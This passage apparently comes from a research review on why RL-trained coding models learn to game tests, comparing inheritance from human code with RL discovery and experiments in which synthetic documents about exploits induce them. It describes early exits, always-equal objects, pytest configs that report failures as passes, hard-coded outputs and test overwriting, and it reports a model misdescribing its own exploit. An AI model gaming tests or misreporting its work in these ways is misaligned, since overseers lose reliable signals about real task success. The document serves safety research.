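Experiments with weak tests tend to find inheritance, while experiments with test tampering tend to find amplification. Li and colleagues suggest that the two kinds may differ in how many prompts reward the same exploit. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, the rewarded mistakes were specific to individual tasks, and their share did not grow. In the arithmetic puzzle with an editable test file, RL amplified test rewriting, which works on every puzzle.

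*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) is also consistent with this view. In its tasks, a model must infer a general rule from examples, such as "trains carrying red cars go east", but models trained with RL often listed the label of each example instead. This shortcut passes any verifier that checks only those examples. In controlled training, such a verifier led models to adopt the shortcut, while a verifier that also tested disguised versions of the same task eliminated it.

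Li and colleagues present this explanation as a hypothesis, since nobody has measured how widely the model's mistakes were shared across tasks in those earlier experiments. The weak-test results also don't fully match it, because mistakes confined to a few tasks should have become rarer, but their share in the Qwen and Llama runs stayed about the same. Training changed those models only slightly, so the suppression may have been too weak to detect.

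It is also uncertain whether the result applies to code. In the multiplication experiment, a shared mistake meant an identical two-digit answer, while two lookup tables for different programming problems share a method but hardly any text. Hard-coding spread in SimHack, which rewarded it on every problem. That spread suggests that reinforcing a method on one problem can make it more likely on another even when the code is different.

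EleutherAI offers some evidence that this kind of transfer varies between models. Its researchers found it harder than expected to produce exploits through RL on about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit, and they suspect that Qwen3 models tend not to carry a tendency to exploit from one problem to another. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models did so much more readily in fine-tuning experiments. Deng and colleagues also used Qwen3, and exploits did become dominant, but in each of their environments one trick worked on every problem. If transfer is weak in Qwen3, an exploit may have to work that consistently before it can spread.

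### A recipe can only amplify what the model samples

Supporters of the inheritance view can reply that no recipe reinforces an exploit the model never produces. Prime Intellect found that when the recipe was held fixed, words that were more common at the start usually took over sooner. It also lists a nonzero starting probability as a condition for any takeover. The starting rate can still matter even when differences between recipes hide its effect.

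Neither of the two main studies explains how a model first finds an exploit. Li and colleagues put the wrong answers into the model's supervised training, so it could produce them from the first RL step. When the starting model shows no exploits on a prompt, SimHack substitutes a small positive probability, so it assumes an exploit can appear there. Deng and colleagues tested only one model family on two loopholes they had deliberately built, and the simulator predicted results for new recipes only on the same pool of problems. Results might differ for a loophole that the starting model almost never exploits.

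Researchers could compare the two factors directly by fine-tuning copies of a model to start with different exploit rates, then training each copy under several recipes. If the recipe matters more, changing the number of rollouts or the order of the problems should change when exploits first appear by more than, for example, a tenfold change in the starting rate does.

The training recipe can still affect whether a run finds an exploit, because it sets the number of samples. Suppose the starting model produces an exploit once in 100,000 attempts, and that rate stays constant until the first success. With 16 prompts per step and 16 rollouts per prompt, a 200-step run draws 51,200 samples and has a 40% chance of finding the exploit at least once. With 64 rollouts per prompt, the chance is 87%. One team may therefore find an exploit that another team misses with the same starting model, just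 because it drew more samples.

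## Do human repositories contain these habits, and do models copy them?

If models learn their first exploits from human code, public repositories must contain something like those exploits. This is fairly easy to check, because software engineers have counted disabled tests, missing assertions and faked components for years. Showing that a model's exploit came from such code is much harder, partly because the lines that game a test are often the same lines a careful developer would write.

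### When skipping and faking are good practice

A skip marker is a line above a test that stops the test runner from running it. An expected-failure marker lets the test run but keeps its failure from counting against the build. The Chromium browser's *On disabling tests* recommends disabling a test that cannot run in a particular configuration, is temporarily broken by another change, is flaky (passes and fails on the same code), or does not work yet.

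In test-driven development, programmers write tests before the code, so it is normal for a test to fail until somebody builds the feature. *Unit testing, model validation, and biological simulation* (Sarma, Jacobs and colleagues, 2015) describes this practice in OpenWorm, a project to simulate a roundworm. Marking such a test as an expected failure keeps it from obscuring real failures.

Test doubles replace parts of a program that would make a test slow or unpredictable, such as a database or a web service. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) distinguishes five types. A dummy is only a placeholder, a stub returns preset answers, and a fake is a simplified working version. Spies and mocks also check how the program used them. In practice, developers call all five types mocks.

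The two Python tests below both use a standard tool, `patch`, which temporarily replaces a function:

```python
# Replaces a web service. The calculation still runs.
@patch("shop.fetch_exchange_rate", return_value=1.25)
def test_price(fetch):
    assert shop.price_in_dollars(100) == 125

# Replaces the calculation itself. Nothing is tested.
@patch("shop.price_in_dollars", return_value=125)
def test_price(price):
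    assert shop.price_in_dollars(100) == 125
```

The first is good practice because the test no longer depends on today's exchange rate. The second compares 125 with 125 and would pass even if the real function were empty. An automatic search for `patch` finds both, so counts of skips and mocks in repositories give at most an upper bound on test gaming.

### Disabled tests and ignored failures

Kim, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *How Disabled Tests Manifest in Test Maintainability Challenges?*, studied about 122,000 commits in 15 open-source Java systems. They looked for changes that disabled a test by adding the `@Ignore` annotation, setting a parameter, removing the annotation that marks it as a test, or commenting it out. They found 3,111 such changes in 949 commits, about 0.8% of all the commits studied. By the end of the five-year study period, developers had re-enabled 918 of the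 3,017 affected tests and deleted 848. The other 1,251 (41%) were still disabled.

Developers' reasons for disabling tests matter more to the inheritance view than the totals. Kim and colleagues read commit messages, comments and bug reports for a sample of disabled tests and sorted 327 cases by motive. In 133 cases, the developer was hiding a test failure. These include 81 tests disabled during work on a bug, 42 flaky tests, and 7 tests for bugs that nobody intended to fix. In another 78 cases, developers disabled tests as a precaution while they changed a feature, and in 38 they planned to run the tests by hand.

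Developers disabled many of these tests for a good reason but left them disabled after that reason was gone. In a sample of 141 tests that were still disabled, developers had already fixed the related issue for 68%. They re-enabled only 7 of the 42 flaky tests.

Flaky tests give developers good reason to distrust failures. Gruber and Fraser (2022) surveyed 335 software professionals for *A Survey on How Test Flakiness Affects Developers*, and 51% reported flaky failures at least weekly. On a scale from 0 (never) to 4 (always), the average rating for rerunning failed tests without analysing them was 2.1, close to "sometimes". A model trained on code from such projects could learn that a failure often comes from a faulty test, and that disabling the test is a normal response.

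Developers also ignore failures without touching the tests. For *Beyond the YAML File* (2026), Khatami, Brandt and Zaidman read the histories of 21 projects that run automatic checks through GitHub Actions. Failures occurred in 17 of them. Developers fixed some failures within a day in 13 projects, left some for later in 6, and ignored or abandoned some in 4 (a project could be in more than one group). In one project, a reviewer approved a change while the build for the Fedora operating system was failing, commenting that the failure was unrelated. The researchers chose the projects for variety, so these counts do not estimate how common each response is, but fixing the problem was the usual one.

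Commits that loosen a test are less well documented. *PyNose* (2021), a study of Python testing, searched the histories of 450 mature projects for recurring changes to test files. In six projects, developers had replaced an exact comparison with a pattern match, and one developer described the result as "a more permissive comparison". Other developers replaced a single right answer with a list of acceptable ones, while some changes made a check stricter. The analysis did not establish whether the loosened tests had been failing, so it does not show how often developers weaken a test just to make it pass. Kim and colleagues left out a related habit, commenting out individual assertions while the rest of the test still runs.

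What a model could learn from these habits depends on the form of its training data. The final version of a file shows a skipped test but not the failure that led to it, and it shows no trace of a deleted test. Only commit histories, discussions and comments connect the failure to the decision to skip or delete the test. A model trained mostly on finished files would learn how to write a skip marker, but would have fewer chances to learn that skipping a test gets rid of a failure.

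### Tests that pass without checking anything

Some tests pass because their assertions never run. Researchers call them rotten green tests, after the colour that test tools use for a pass. Martinez, Etien and colleagues (2019), in *RTj*, built a tool that records which lines each test executes and applied it to 67 popular Java projects. It found 427 rotten green tests in 26 of them:

| Type | Tests | Projects |
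|---|---|---|
| The assertion sits in a branch that does not run | 253 | 18 |
| The assertion never runs for another reason | 110 | 16 |
| The test returns early, before its assertions | 48 | 6 |
| The developer wrote an assertion that always fails, in place of an explicit failure command | 16 | 6 |

One project, Optaplanner, had 111 of the 427. In a test from Alibaba's Sentinel, the assertion is inside a loop over a list that is always empty. Some tests of the first type are harmless, such as one with separate assertions for different versions of Java, which can only run one set at a time.

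*PyNose* counted related weaknesses in the 248 projects in its dataset that used Python's built-in test framework, which had 96,736 test cases in total. Tests with no assertion were among the most common problems it found, although its detector sometimes missed assertions written for another framework. Completely empty tests appeared in 0.7% of test classes and 17.7% of projects. The tool also looks for assertions that cannot fail, such as `assertTrue(True)` or a comparison of a value with itself. It detects the built-in framework's skip decorators but not the equivalent pytest markers, so it misses some skipped tests in Python code.

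Even a test with working assertions may not check everything it runs. In *A Comprehensive Study of Pseudo-tested Methods*, Vera-Pérez, Danglot and colleagues (2018) studied 28,808 methods (functions that belong to a class) from 21 Java projects. They deleted the body of each method, or made it return a fixed value, and reran the tests. For 2,540 methods, or 9%, every test still passed. The share ranged from 1% to 46% across projects.

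One of these methods was meant to write the same data to two output streams. Its test checked only that the two streams matched, which they also did when both were empty. The repair system GenProg exploited the same kind of weakness. The developers who wrote such tests were not trying to cheat. When Vera-Pérez and colleagues reviewed 101 such methods with the developers of three projects, the developers considered only 30 worth the effort of better tests.

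Rotten tests and unchecked methods are better evidence of loopholes than of a habit of exploiting them, because the programmers mostly seem to have been unaware that their tests checked so little. A model that learns to write similar tests gains nothing in RL if the trainer supplies the tests. It could gain a good deal in an environment like the one in SimHack, where the model could define the `run_tests()` function, because an ordinary weak test would earn the reward.

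### Matching exploits with habits

Some exploits don't involve changing the tests. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on training a language model for coding and other tasks, describes agents that downloaded a project's published fix and used it to write their own patch. Human developers routinely do this when they backport a fix, copying it from a newer version of the software to an older one. Copying the fix is an exploit here only because the training task was meant to reward working out the repair.

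The table pairs this and the other common exploits with the closest human habit.

| Exploit | Nearest human habit | How close they are |
|---|---|---|
| Skipping or deleting tests | Disabling a flaky or broken test | Very close. The code is the same, and the developer may also want to hide a failure |
| Fetching the published fix | Backporting a fix | Very close. Only the purpose of the task differs |
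| Making the checking function always return True, as in Countdown-Code | Stubbing a component with a preset answer | Close in form, but a normal stub replaces something the test depends on, not the check |
| Hard-coding the expected outputs | Stubs, and placeholder functions that return a constant | Close in form, but the developer intends to replace the placeholder |
| Changing the problem to an easier one | Updating an expected value when requirements change | Fairly close, but the developer is entitled to change the requirements |
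| Making the test runner report failures as passes | Marking known failures as expected | Fairly close, but the marker names a particular test and leaves a visible record |
| Exiting with a success code before the assertions | Returning early from a test | Loose. A return ends one test, while the exit ends the whole process |
| Returning an object that equals everything | Comparing a value with itself, or using `mock.ANY` for a value that does not matter | Distant. The human versions are in the test, while the exploit is in the program's answer |

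The last pair uses an ordinary mechanism for an unusual purpose. There is almost no legitimate reason for a function that should return a number to return an object that equals every number. If a model does this without having read about the trick, it has probably combined familiar parts in a new way, as the trial-and-error view predicts.

Exploits near the top of the table should be the easiest to inherit. Hard-coding was by far the most common hack in the X-Coder rollouts, which fits this prediction, but it is also simple and needs no access to the test files. A model can skip a test only if it can edit the tests or their settings, so the mix of exploits in a run depends heavily on what the environment allows. A fairer comparison would offer several loopholes that take about the same amount of code and earn the same reward, but differ in how often human programmers write something similar.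 If the model inherits exploits from pretraining, it should find the familiar ones first.

### Mocks in agents' commits

If models copy testing habits from people, the code that agents contribute to public projects should show similar habits. Hora and Robbes analysed 1,254,878 commits from 2025, in 2,168 repositories written mainly in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript. They attributed 48,563 of these commits to coding agents because the author or co-author fields named one, such as Claude, Copilot or Cursor.

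The best-known result is that 36% of agents' commits add mocks to tests, compared with 26% of other commits. The abstract words it that way, but the percentages are shares of commits that add or change test files, not of all commits. Both sets of shares follow from the paper's counts:

| | Agents | Others |
|---|---|---|
| All commits | 48,563 | 1,206,315 |
| Commits that add or change tests | 11,035 (23%) | 158,326 (13%) |
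| Commits that add mocks to tests | 3,934 | 40,966 |
| Mocks as a share of test commits | 36% | 26% |
| Mocks as a share of all commits | 8.1% | 3.4% |

A commit counts as adding a mock if it adds a new name containing a word such as "mock", "stub" or "fake" to a test file, or uses one of a few standard patching tools. A manual check of 100 such commits found that 94 did add mocks. The count includes mocks whether or not they were appropriate. The human comparison group also includes some chatbot code, because the author fields don't show when a developer has pasted it in.

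Agents may be more active in projects that mock often, so Hora and Robbes compared agents with other contributors to the same repositories. In 179 repositories with at least 50 agent commits, the median mock share was 36% for agents and 28% for others, a small effect by the usual statistical standard. In 282 repositories with 10 to 49 agent commits, the medians were 27% and 24%, a negligible effect.

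Copying would explain why agents often use mocks, since a quarter of other contributors' test commits also add them. It does not by itself explain why agents use more, unless the models learned from code with more mocks than these repositories contain. Agents may also copy from the project they are working on instead of from pretraining. The developers of Home Assistant, a home-automation project, instruct agents to mock external services, and 61 of the agents' 87 test commits there added mocks. The developers of another project, browser-use, forbid mocks except for language models, and Hora and Robbes found only five agent commits with mocks there. However, Home Assistant works with many outside devices and services, so its developers would probably need mocks even without the instruction.

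Amplification during training could also produce the gap. Tests with mocks are easier to pass because they have fewer parts that can fail, so RL would favour mocks if the reward depended on tests that the agent wrote. But recipes such as Rufus-Air grade with their own tests, so a mock in the agent's tests does not directly increase the reward. For amplification to explain the gap, some developers must reward agents for passing tests that the agents wrote, or the habit must spread from other training tasks.

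Agents may also just do different work from humans. *Human-Agent versus Human Pull Requests* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) compared 6,582 pull requests (proposed changes to a project) that involved agents with 3,122 that showed no sign of them. A follow-up, *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026), summarises the results. The two groups included tests at similar rates, 42.9% and 40.0%. When code and tests changed together, the odds of adding new tests were 1.79 times as high for agents, while humans more often changed or deleted existing tests. New tests are more likely to introduce new mock names, so this difference would raise the agents' mock share even if both groups had the same habits.

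A rough calculation suggests that the mix of work explains part of the gap. Suppose half of the other contributors' test commits add new tests. Odds 1.79 times as high would put the agents' share at 64%. Suppose also that, for everyone, 40% of commits with new tests introduce a mock, compared with 12% of commits that only edit old tests. The expected mock shares are then

$$0.50 \times 0.40 + 0.50 \times 0.12 = 26\%$$

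for the other contributors and

$$0.64 \times 0.40 + 0.36 \times 0.12 \approx 30\%$$

for agents. That accounts for four of the ten points. The 40% and 12% are invented to match the observed 26%, and the odds come from a different set of projects, so the true contribution could be much larger or smaller.

None of these comparisons suggests that agents damage existing tests in public projects more than people do. Milanese and colleagues found only negligible differences in test smells, the standard signs of poorly designed tests. Agents' tests can still be weak. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) examined 4,882 pull requests from five coding agents. Among those that changed both code and tests, the agents' tests increased coverage, the share of changed lines that tests run, in only 35.9% of Java cases and 22.5% of Python cases. The analysis has no human comparison group,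 and a test that doesn't increase coverage may still improve the checking of lines that were already covered.

Commits also cannot show which stage of training produced a habit, because the agents that wrote them had already been fine-tuned and, in many cases, trained with RL. A better experiment would give the same test-writing tasks to a base model and to versions of it after instruction tuning and after RL. If the base model already used mocks as much as the final one, RL could not have caused the habit.

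Purely human code is also becoming harder to find. In repositories created in 2025, agents made 17% of the test commits and 19% of the commits that added mocks, compared with 7% and 9% across all the repositories. Models pretrained on this code will learn some of their testing habits from earlier models. An exploit could then spread from one model to another through public repositories, even if nobody deliberately distilled one from the other.

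### How to test for descent

A resemblance between an exploit and a human habit does not show that the model learned the exploit from human code. Researchers could test this by tracing the exploit back to particular training documents, or by pretraining a model without the relevant code and checking whether the exploit still appears. No published study appears to have done either for test gaming.

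Tracing usually relies on gradients, the directions in which training on a given text moves the model's weights. For a document $d$ and an exploit $y$, a simple influence score is

$$I(d, y) = \nabla_\theta \log p(d) \cdot \nabla_\theta \log p(y)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model assigns to a text and $\theta$ stands for its weights. A positive score means that a small update towards the document also makes the exploit more likely. In principle, a researcher could calculate this score for every test file in the pretraining data and see which ones rank highest.

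Tracing a behaviour to its training data can mislead even in a much smaller problem. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, planted a behaviour with a known cause in a 1.5-billion-parameter model during RL, then tried to find the training steps responsible. Ranking the steps by gradient size alone, with no information about the behaviour, did 4.2 to 4.5 times better than chance. On two of three runs, this matched or beat the best method that did use such information. Much of the apparent success of tracing therefore came from some steps changing the model more than others. A signal based on the gradient of the tokens that triggered the behaviour did hold up in all three runs. Pretraining data would be harder to search, because it contains far more candidates and nobody knows the true cause in advance.

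A high score may also reflect similar wording. In *DataDignity* (2026), Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier knew which article supported each answer because they had trained the models further on made-up encyclopedia articles. They included decoys on the same topics without the crucial facts, because a tracing method can otherwise succeed by matching topics or words. For an early exit, the obvious decoys would be programs that call `os._exit(0)` for legitimate reasons. A convincing trace would have to rank files where the call hides a test failure above files where it just ends a process.

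Tracing methods can also disagree, and *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone could choose whichever one supports the claim they prefer. Researchers on either side of this dispute should state which method they will use before they see the results.

Removing the code and retraining would give stronger evidence, because it changes the suspected cause. A researcher could pretrain one small model on a full set of code and another on the same set without the files that contain skipped tests, then train both with the same RL in an environment that rewards skipping. If the habit came from the removed files, the second model should start skipping tests later or not at all. If skipping is easy to find by trial and error, the delay should be small. Both models would need several RL runs, because when skipping starts can vary widely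 between runs.

It is hard to remove the habit from the pretraining data without also making the model worse at testing. Hora and Robbes found commits adding mocks in 1,381 of the 1,779 repositories with test commits. A model pretrained without any of that code might fail to exploit tests because it knew little about them. It would help to compare it with a control model pretrained with the same amount of unrelated test code removed, and to use an environment that also rewards hard-coding. If the model pretrained without skipped tests was slow to skip tests but hard-coded answers as early as the others, general weakness would probably not explain the delay.

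A narrower version would keep the skip markers and remove only text that shows why people use them, such as comments and commit messages about disabling a test because it fails. The model could still learn how to skip a test but would have fewer examples of why someone might. This would separate learning the method from learning its use, and the inheritance and trial-and-error views disagree about how a model learns the use.

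Developers have so far tended to add training data instead of removing it. *MiMo-V2.6* reports that early experiments showed a tendency towards reward hacking, and that adding alignment examples during mid-training, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, improved the model's alignment. This does not show where the tendency came from, since new examples could suppress a habit from any source. Similarly, experiments that add documents about exploits show what a model can learn from such text, not what it had already learned from ordinary code.

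## Does reading about an exploit lead a model to use it?

Public text includes descriptions of exploits as well as examples of them. Research papers explain how a program can end a test run early, and blog posts list tricks that coding models have used. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) notes that today's agents learn from internet text that includes discussion of AI misbehaviour, which could shape their expectations of how an AI behaves. A model could therefore get its first exploit from a description, even if it had seen nothing similar in human code.

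A description of an exploit can give a model knowledge of it, which is the ability to name, recognise or write the exploit when asked. The description can also change the model's inclination, which is how likely it is to use the exploit on a task that does not ask for it. Knowledge can exist without inclination. For example, most Python programmers know how to end a process with a success code, but very few do it to get past a failing test.

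A model can also know about an exploit without being inclined to use it, and that inclination can change while the knowledge stays the same. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B with a prompt that described three exploits and said that only dangerously misaligned AIs would use them. The model learned to use them anyway. After training, it still identified them as reward hacks in multiple-choice questions, as it had before. But when the researchers asked about its own use of an exploit, it often described the exploit as a way to prevent reward hacking. In a related result, EleutherAI found that fine-tuning on examples of exploits mostly made models more reliable at exploits they could already find when told to look.

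To study the effect of reading, researchers generate thousands of synthetic documents that look like ordinary articles, papers or blog posts. Before any RL, they train a model to predict this text, as in pretraining.

### Documents about how Claude behaves

Anthropic published an early experiment of this kind, *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, in January 2025 and described it as preliminary. Hu, Wright and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write two sets of documents about a fictional world. In one set, Claude always exploits its reward when it gets the chance, and its training environments are full of loopholes. In the other, Claude never exploits its reward, and the environments are secure. Both sets discuss reward hacking in similar vocabulary without demonstrating it.

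The researchers trained several pretrained models on one set or the other for three passes. The first set had 149.9 million tokens and the second 92.3 million. Most of the change in behaviour came within the first 59 million tokens of training, so the difference in size probably mattered little.

The researchers' main test used general office tasks that encouraged shortcuts, such as writing a glowing review of a phone from its specifications. They also measured reward-seeking reasoning, in which the model's private notes discuss how to maximise its reward. In a coding test, they gave the model short Python exercises and the program that would grade its answers. The model could overwrite the test function, and comments in the grading program described this flaw.

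| | No documents | "Claude always exploits" | "Claude never exploits" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting on office tasks, largest model | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Exploiting on office tasks, Haiku | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Reward-seeking reasoning, largest model | 0.5% | 7.3% | 2.2% |
| Reward-seeking reasoning, Haiku | 0.1% | 4.5% | 0.3% |
| Attempts to overwrite the Python tests, Haiku | 0.02% | 0.09% | 0.01% |

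The Python figures come from models that had also gone through a short round of RL that rewarded only answer format. Because the prompt showed every model the loophole, the documents' effect is unlikely to come from teaching the technique, and more plausibly comes from changing the models' tendency to use it. Only the model trained on documents saying that Claude always exploits successfully overwrote the tests, and it did so in 0.03% of attempts. At that rate, a run with 512 rollouts per step would sample a success about once every six or seven steps.

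The office tasks are weaker evidence because some of their criteria were loose. One was whether the response used overly complex language, which an honest response might also do. The effect also varied between models. The documents about a Claude that exploits did not increase exploiting in one of the larger models, and those about a Claude that doesn't exploit did not reduce it in a small model that struggled to stay on task.

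Later training weakened the effect. Hu, Wright and colleagues continued training the Haiku models with methods closer to those used for a real assistant, either supervised examples or RL for helpful and harmless behaviour. Attempts to overwrite tests fell to zero or a rate indistinguishable from zero. On the office tasks, a slight increase in exploiting remained after every method, though some of these differences may be noise. Effects tended to survive RL better than supervised training. The researchers suggest this is because supervised training uses text from outside the model, while RL uses the model's own responses, which the documents have already influenced.

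In a further experiment, the researchers gave models supervised training and then RL in a simple environment that rewarded both honest and exploitative answers. Exploiting increased in all the models, including those that had read no documents. Reading about a Claude that exploits did, however, lead to much more reward-seeking reasoning.

### Seventy thousand documents about three exploits

A more direct test for code came from the UK AI Security Institute in March 2026. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom used open models and tools to reproduce a 2025 Anthropic experiment. Like several of the experiments below, it mainly examined whether learning to exploit tests makes a model misbehave on unrelated tasks, and the results on that question are mixed.

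The documents described three familiar pytest exploits: the early exit, the object that equals everything, and the configuration file that reports failures as passes. The researchers used two sizes of Olmo 3, an open model family, and two of OpenAI's GPT-OSS. Each model went through four stages:

1. It trained on about 70,000 synthetic documents for two passes, or about 150 million tokens, with no ordinary text mixed in.
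2. It learned to follow instructions from 100,000 ordinary examples.
3. The researchers tested whether it knew about the exploits and whether it used them.
4. It went through RL on programming contest problems with all three loopholes open. The prompt did not mention any exploit. Each model had two RL runs with different random seeds.

The documents increased the models' knowledge of the exploits. When asked general questions about reward hacking, models that had read the documents mentioned the specific exploits in 25–30% of answers, compared with 0–7% for the original models.

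Reading about the exploits had much less effect on whether the models used them. Before RL, with no hints in the prompt, models that had read the documents exploited the tests at an extremely low rate, while the original models never did. Mild encouragement in the prompt raised the rate. Golechha and colleagues conclude that the models had learned enough to use the exploits occasionally but still lacked the tendency to do so.

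During RL, both Olmo models learned to exploit the tests in both runs, but neither GPT-OSS model did in either run.

### Why a tiny change in use can matter

A low rate before RL may look like a failure of the documents, but RL needs only a few successes to start from. Let $r$ be the probability that the exploit comes to mind during a rollout, and $u$ the probability that the model then writes it and it works. The exploit rate is

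$$b = r \times u$$

Suppose the documents raise $r$ from 3.5% to 28%, roughly matching the change in how often models mentioned the exploits, and $u$ is one in 10,000. The exploit rate then rises from about one in 286,000 rollouts to one in 36,000. An evaluation with a few thousand samples would probably find nothing at either rate. But over 200 training steps with 512 rollouts each, the chance of sampling at least one exploit rises from 30% to 94%, even if training does not change the rate.

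Raising $u$ tenfold instead, with $r$ still at 3.5%, would give a 97% chance. So if researchers see only that exploits appear sooner, they cannot tell whether knowledge or inclination increased. The calculation also assumes that a model recalls an exploit as often when it writes code as when someone asks about reward hacking. That is unlikely, so the documents' real effect on $r$ could be much smaller.

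When the prompt describes the exploits, $r$ should be close to 1, because every rollout includes the description. Golechha and colleagues gave such a prompt to models that had not read the documents, and it also told them not to use the exploits. All four models learned to exploit the tests under most of the KL penalties tried, although the larger GPT-OSS model did so less consistently. Because of a configuration error, some runs combined the documents with the prompt, and all four models learned to exploit the tests in those runs too.

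The knowledge that the GPT-OSS models gained from the documents was therefore not enough by itself to make them start exploiting during RL, although a reminder in every prompt was enough in the same environment. The tests before RL do not explain why the two families differed. When the prompt described the exploits explicitly, reading the documents made the GPT-OSS models more likely to use them but generally made no difference to the Olmo models. These results would have suggested that GPT-OSS was more likely than Olmo to start exploiting during RL.

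The results may differ between the two families because the models started from different stages of training. The Olmo models had no instruction tuning or RL before they read the documents, while the GPT-OSS models had already been through all of OpenAI's training. That training may have made GPT-OSS less likely to recall an exploit while solving an ordinary problem, or less likely to use one it did recall. Testing the documents on an Olmo model that had finished post-training would help separate the effect of the family from that of the training stage.

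The training setup also favoured exploits. The researchers removed problems that Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 could solve in one try, and it scored only about 5% on the rest. They report that moving to these harder problems made exploiting more consistent. Even dense reading followed by RL did not lead to exploits under every recipe, so they also had to encourage exploration in the runs with documents. They did this with larger groups and a looser limit on how far an update could raise a token's probability.

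The control runs used the same RL but closed the loopholes, so they could not show whether an Olmo model without the documents would have found an exploit on its own.

### Documents that condemn exploits

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues made part of this comparison by training four models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families on 46,695 documents about the same three exploits. The documents were based on seven facts, most of which state that tricks such as ending the process early are misaligned behaviour. They then fine-tuned the models on 50,000 ordinary conversations, after removing any that contained terms connected with the exploits, and ran 500 steps of RL on hard contest problems with a prompt that did not mention reward hacking.

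All four models learned to exploit the tests. Reading that a trick was wrong therefore did not stop them from learning to use it, and text that condemns an exploit in detail still explains how it works.

The researchers also trained versions of two of the models, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and Gemma-3-12B, with only RL or only the documents. Both kinds rarely passed even the exploitable tests. If RL alone had led a model to any of the three exploits, that model should have passed those tests often. In this setup, the two models apparently needed both the documents and RL to exploit the tests. This is the best evidence so far that reading about an exploit can determine whether it emerges in RL, but it comes from only two models.

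The four models read the same documents and trained with the same RL recipe, but they ended up using different exploits. Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B mostly exited early, while Qwen2.5-Coder-14B mostly used the configuration file. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B also exited early, but it started doing so later in training and did it less often. The documents described three exploits, so something else determined which one each model used most. Each model's earlier training may have made one exploit easier to write, or one may have happened to succeed first. Repeating the RL from the same starting model would distinguish these explanations, because ending up with the same exploit each time would point to earlier training.

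The two Qwen models also hard-coded test answers, which was not one of the three exploits. They may have already learned about hard-coding or found it during RL. At most, the documents contributed indirectly, by including trivial outputs that pass tests in their description of reward hacking.

The RL prompt may have given the model another clue about the configuration file. The prompt that the researchers later used with their trained models says that pytest automatically finds and loads any extra files the model creates. If the RL prompt contained the same sentence, it gave the model half of this exploit in every rollout.

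### Documents that approve of exploits

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tried the opposite message. They trained Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 documents that present reward hacking as a helpful way for developers to find flaws in their tests, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary pretraining text. They then ran RL on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so a correct solution would fail and only an exploit could earn the full reward.

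The model that had read the documents learned to exploit faster and more reliably than the original. Nearly all of its runs were exploiting after 10 to 15 of the 24 steps. For both models, the runs that learned to exploit were doing it in almost every rollout by the end.

Jose and Stastny attribute the faster start to both factual knowledge and the positive message. But the RL prompt described the two available exploits, with example code, to every model, so the documents could add little knowledge. A greater inclination to use the exploits is the more likely explanation. Training on documents about an unrelated subject would be a useful control, since any extra round of training might change how quickly a model learns.

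Prompts are a cleaner way to vary inclination because they can describe the same exploits but give different instructions. Golechha and colleagues trained the smaller Olmo model once under each of six prompts, ranging from a request to exploit the tests to a warning that doing so is misaligned. It learned to exploit under all six, soonest when the prompt encouraged it. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues found the same in all four of their models. Prohibitions delayed exploiting and reduced it somewhat but did not stop it. In these experiments, inclination affected when exploits appeared more than whether they appeared. This may be because a model that knows an exploit still tries it occasionally despite the instruction, and is then rewarded for passing the tests.

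Nobody has yet made an equally clean comparison with documents, because the studies with condemning and approving documents used different models, problems and prompts. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) uses contrasting synthetic documents to measure how far a model seeks reward. A similar design could give two copies of a model identical descriptions of an exploit but opposite claims about whether AI models use it. If both copies began exploiting at the same time, knowing about the exploit would matter more than the claims about whether models use it.

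### Exploits without any added documents

Other models have found exploits in RL without any added documents or hints. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (2026), Yudelson and Ivanov trained GPT-OSS-120b and Kimi K2.5, a large open model from Moonshot, on a varied set of exploitable coding environments. They report that both models found their first exploits fairly easily. The exploits included early exits, objects that compare as equal to everything, and changes to the test framework's configuration to skip tests. These closely resemble the three exploits that the UK documents described.

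GPT-OSS-120b therefore found such exploits without the documents in one setup and failed to learn them even with the documents in another. The setups differed in too many ways to identify what caused the different results. Yudelson and Ivanov used more varied environments, some designed to be exploitable, and adjusted the mix of tasks during training to encourage exploration. Even so, Kimi K2.5 never found an exploit in one of the environments, which used software repair tasks. The researchers say the model started with a lower tendency to exploit and was harder to train.

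Their results weaken the claim that a model must be given special documents before RL can find an exploit. Reading could still be the source, because both models could have read about these tricks in pretraining. GPT-OSS could also have learned them during OpenAI's own RL. Yudelson and Ivanov add that Anthropic reportedly had great difficulty getting Claude to find exploits without documents or prompts, so some models may need much more help than others.

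### From synthetic documents to ordinary pretraining

The synthetic documents differ from ordinary web text in ways that probably exaggerate their influence. The models in the UK experiment trained on about 150 million tokens of these documents, all of them about exploits. That would be 0.003% of a five-trillion-token pretraining corpus. A very large corpus could conceivably contain that much text about exploits, but the text would be scattered among documents on other subjects.

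Researchers also add the synthetic documents at the end of pretraining or just after it, so the model has little time to forget them before RL, but a web page about test exploits could appear at any point in pretraining, even with trillions of tokens still to come. Synthetic documents repeat a few facts in many forms, while real discussions are less consistent and often less precise. Hu, Wright and colleagues call the large volume of synthetic text a key limitation and say their method made the facts artificially prominent.

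Diluting the documents with ordinary text would partially test this. Jose and Stastny's main training mixture was half synthetic documents. They also trained versions of their model on mixtures with 10% and 1% synthetic documents, but used them to measure misalignment before RL, not how soon exploits appeared in training. Even the 1% mixture was more than 300 times as dense as the imagined pretraining corpus.

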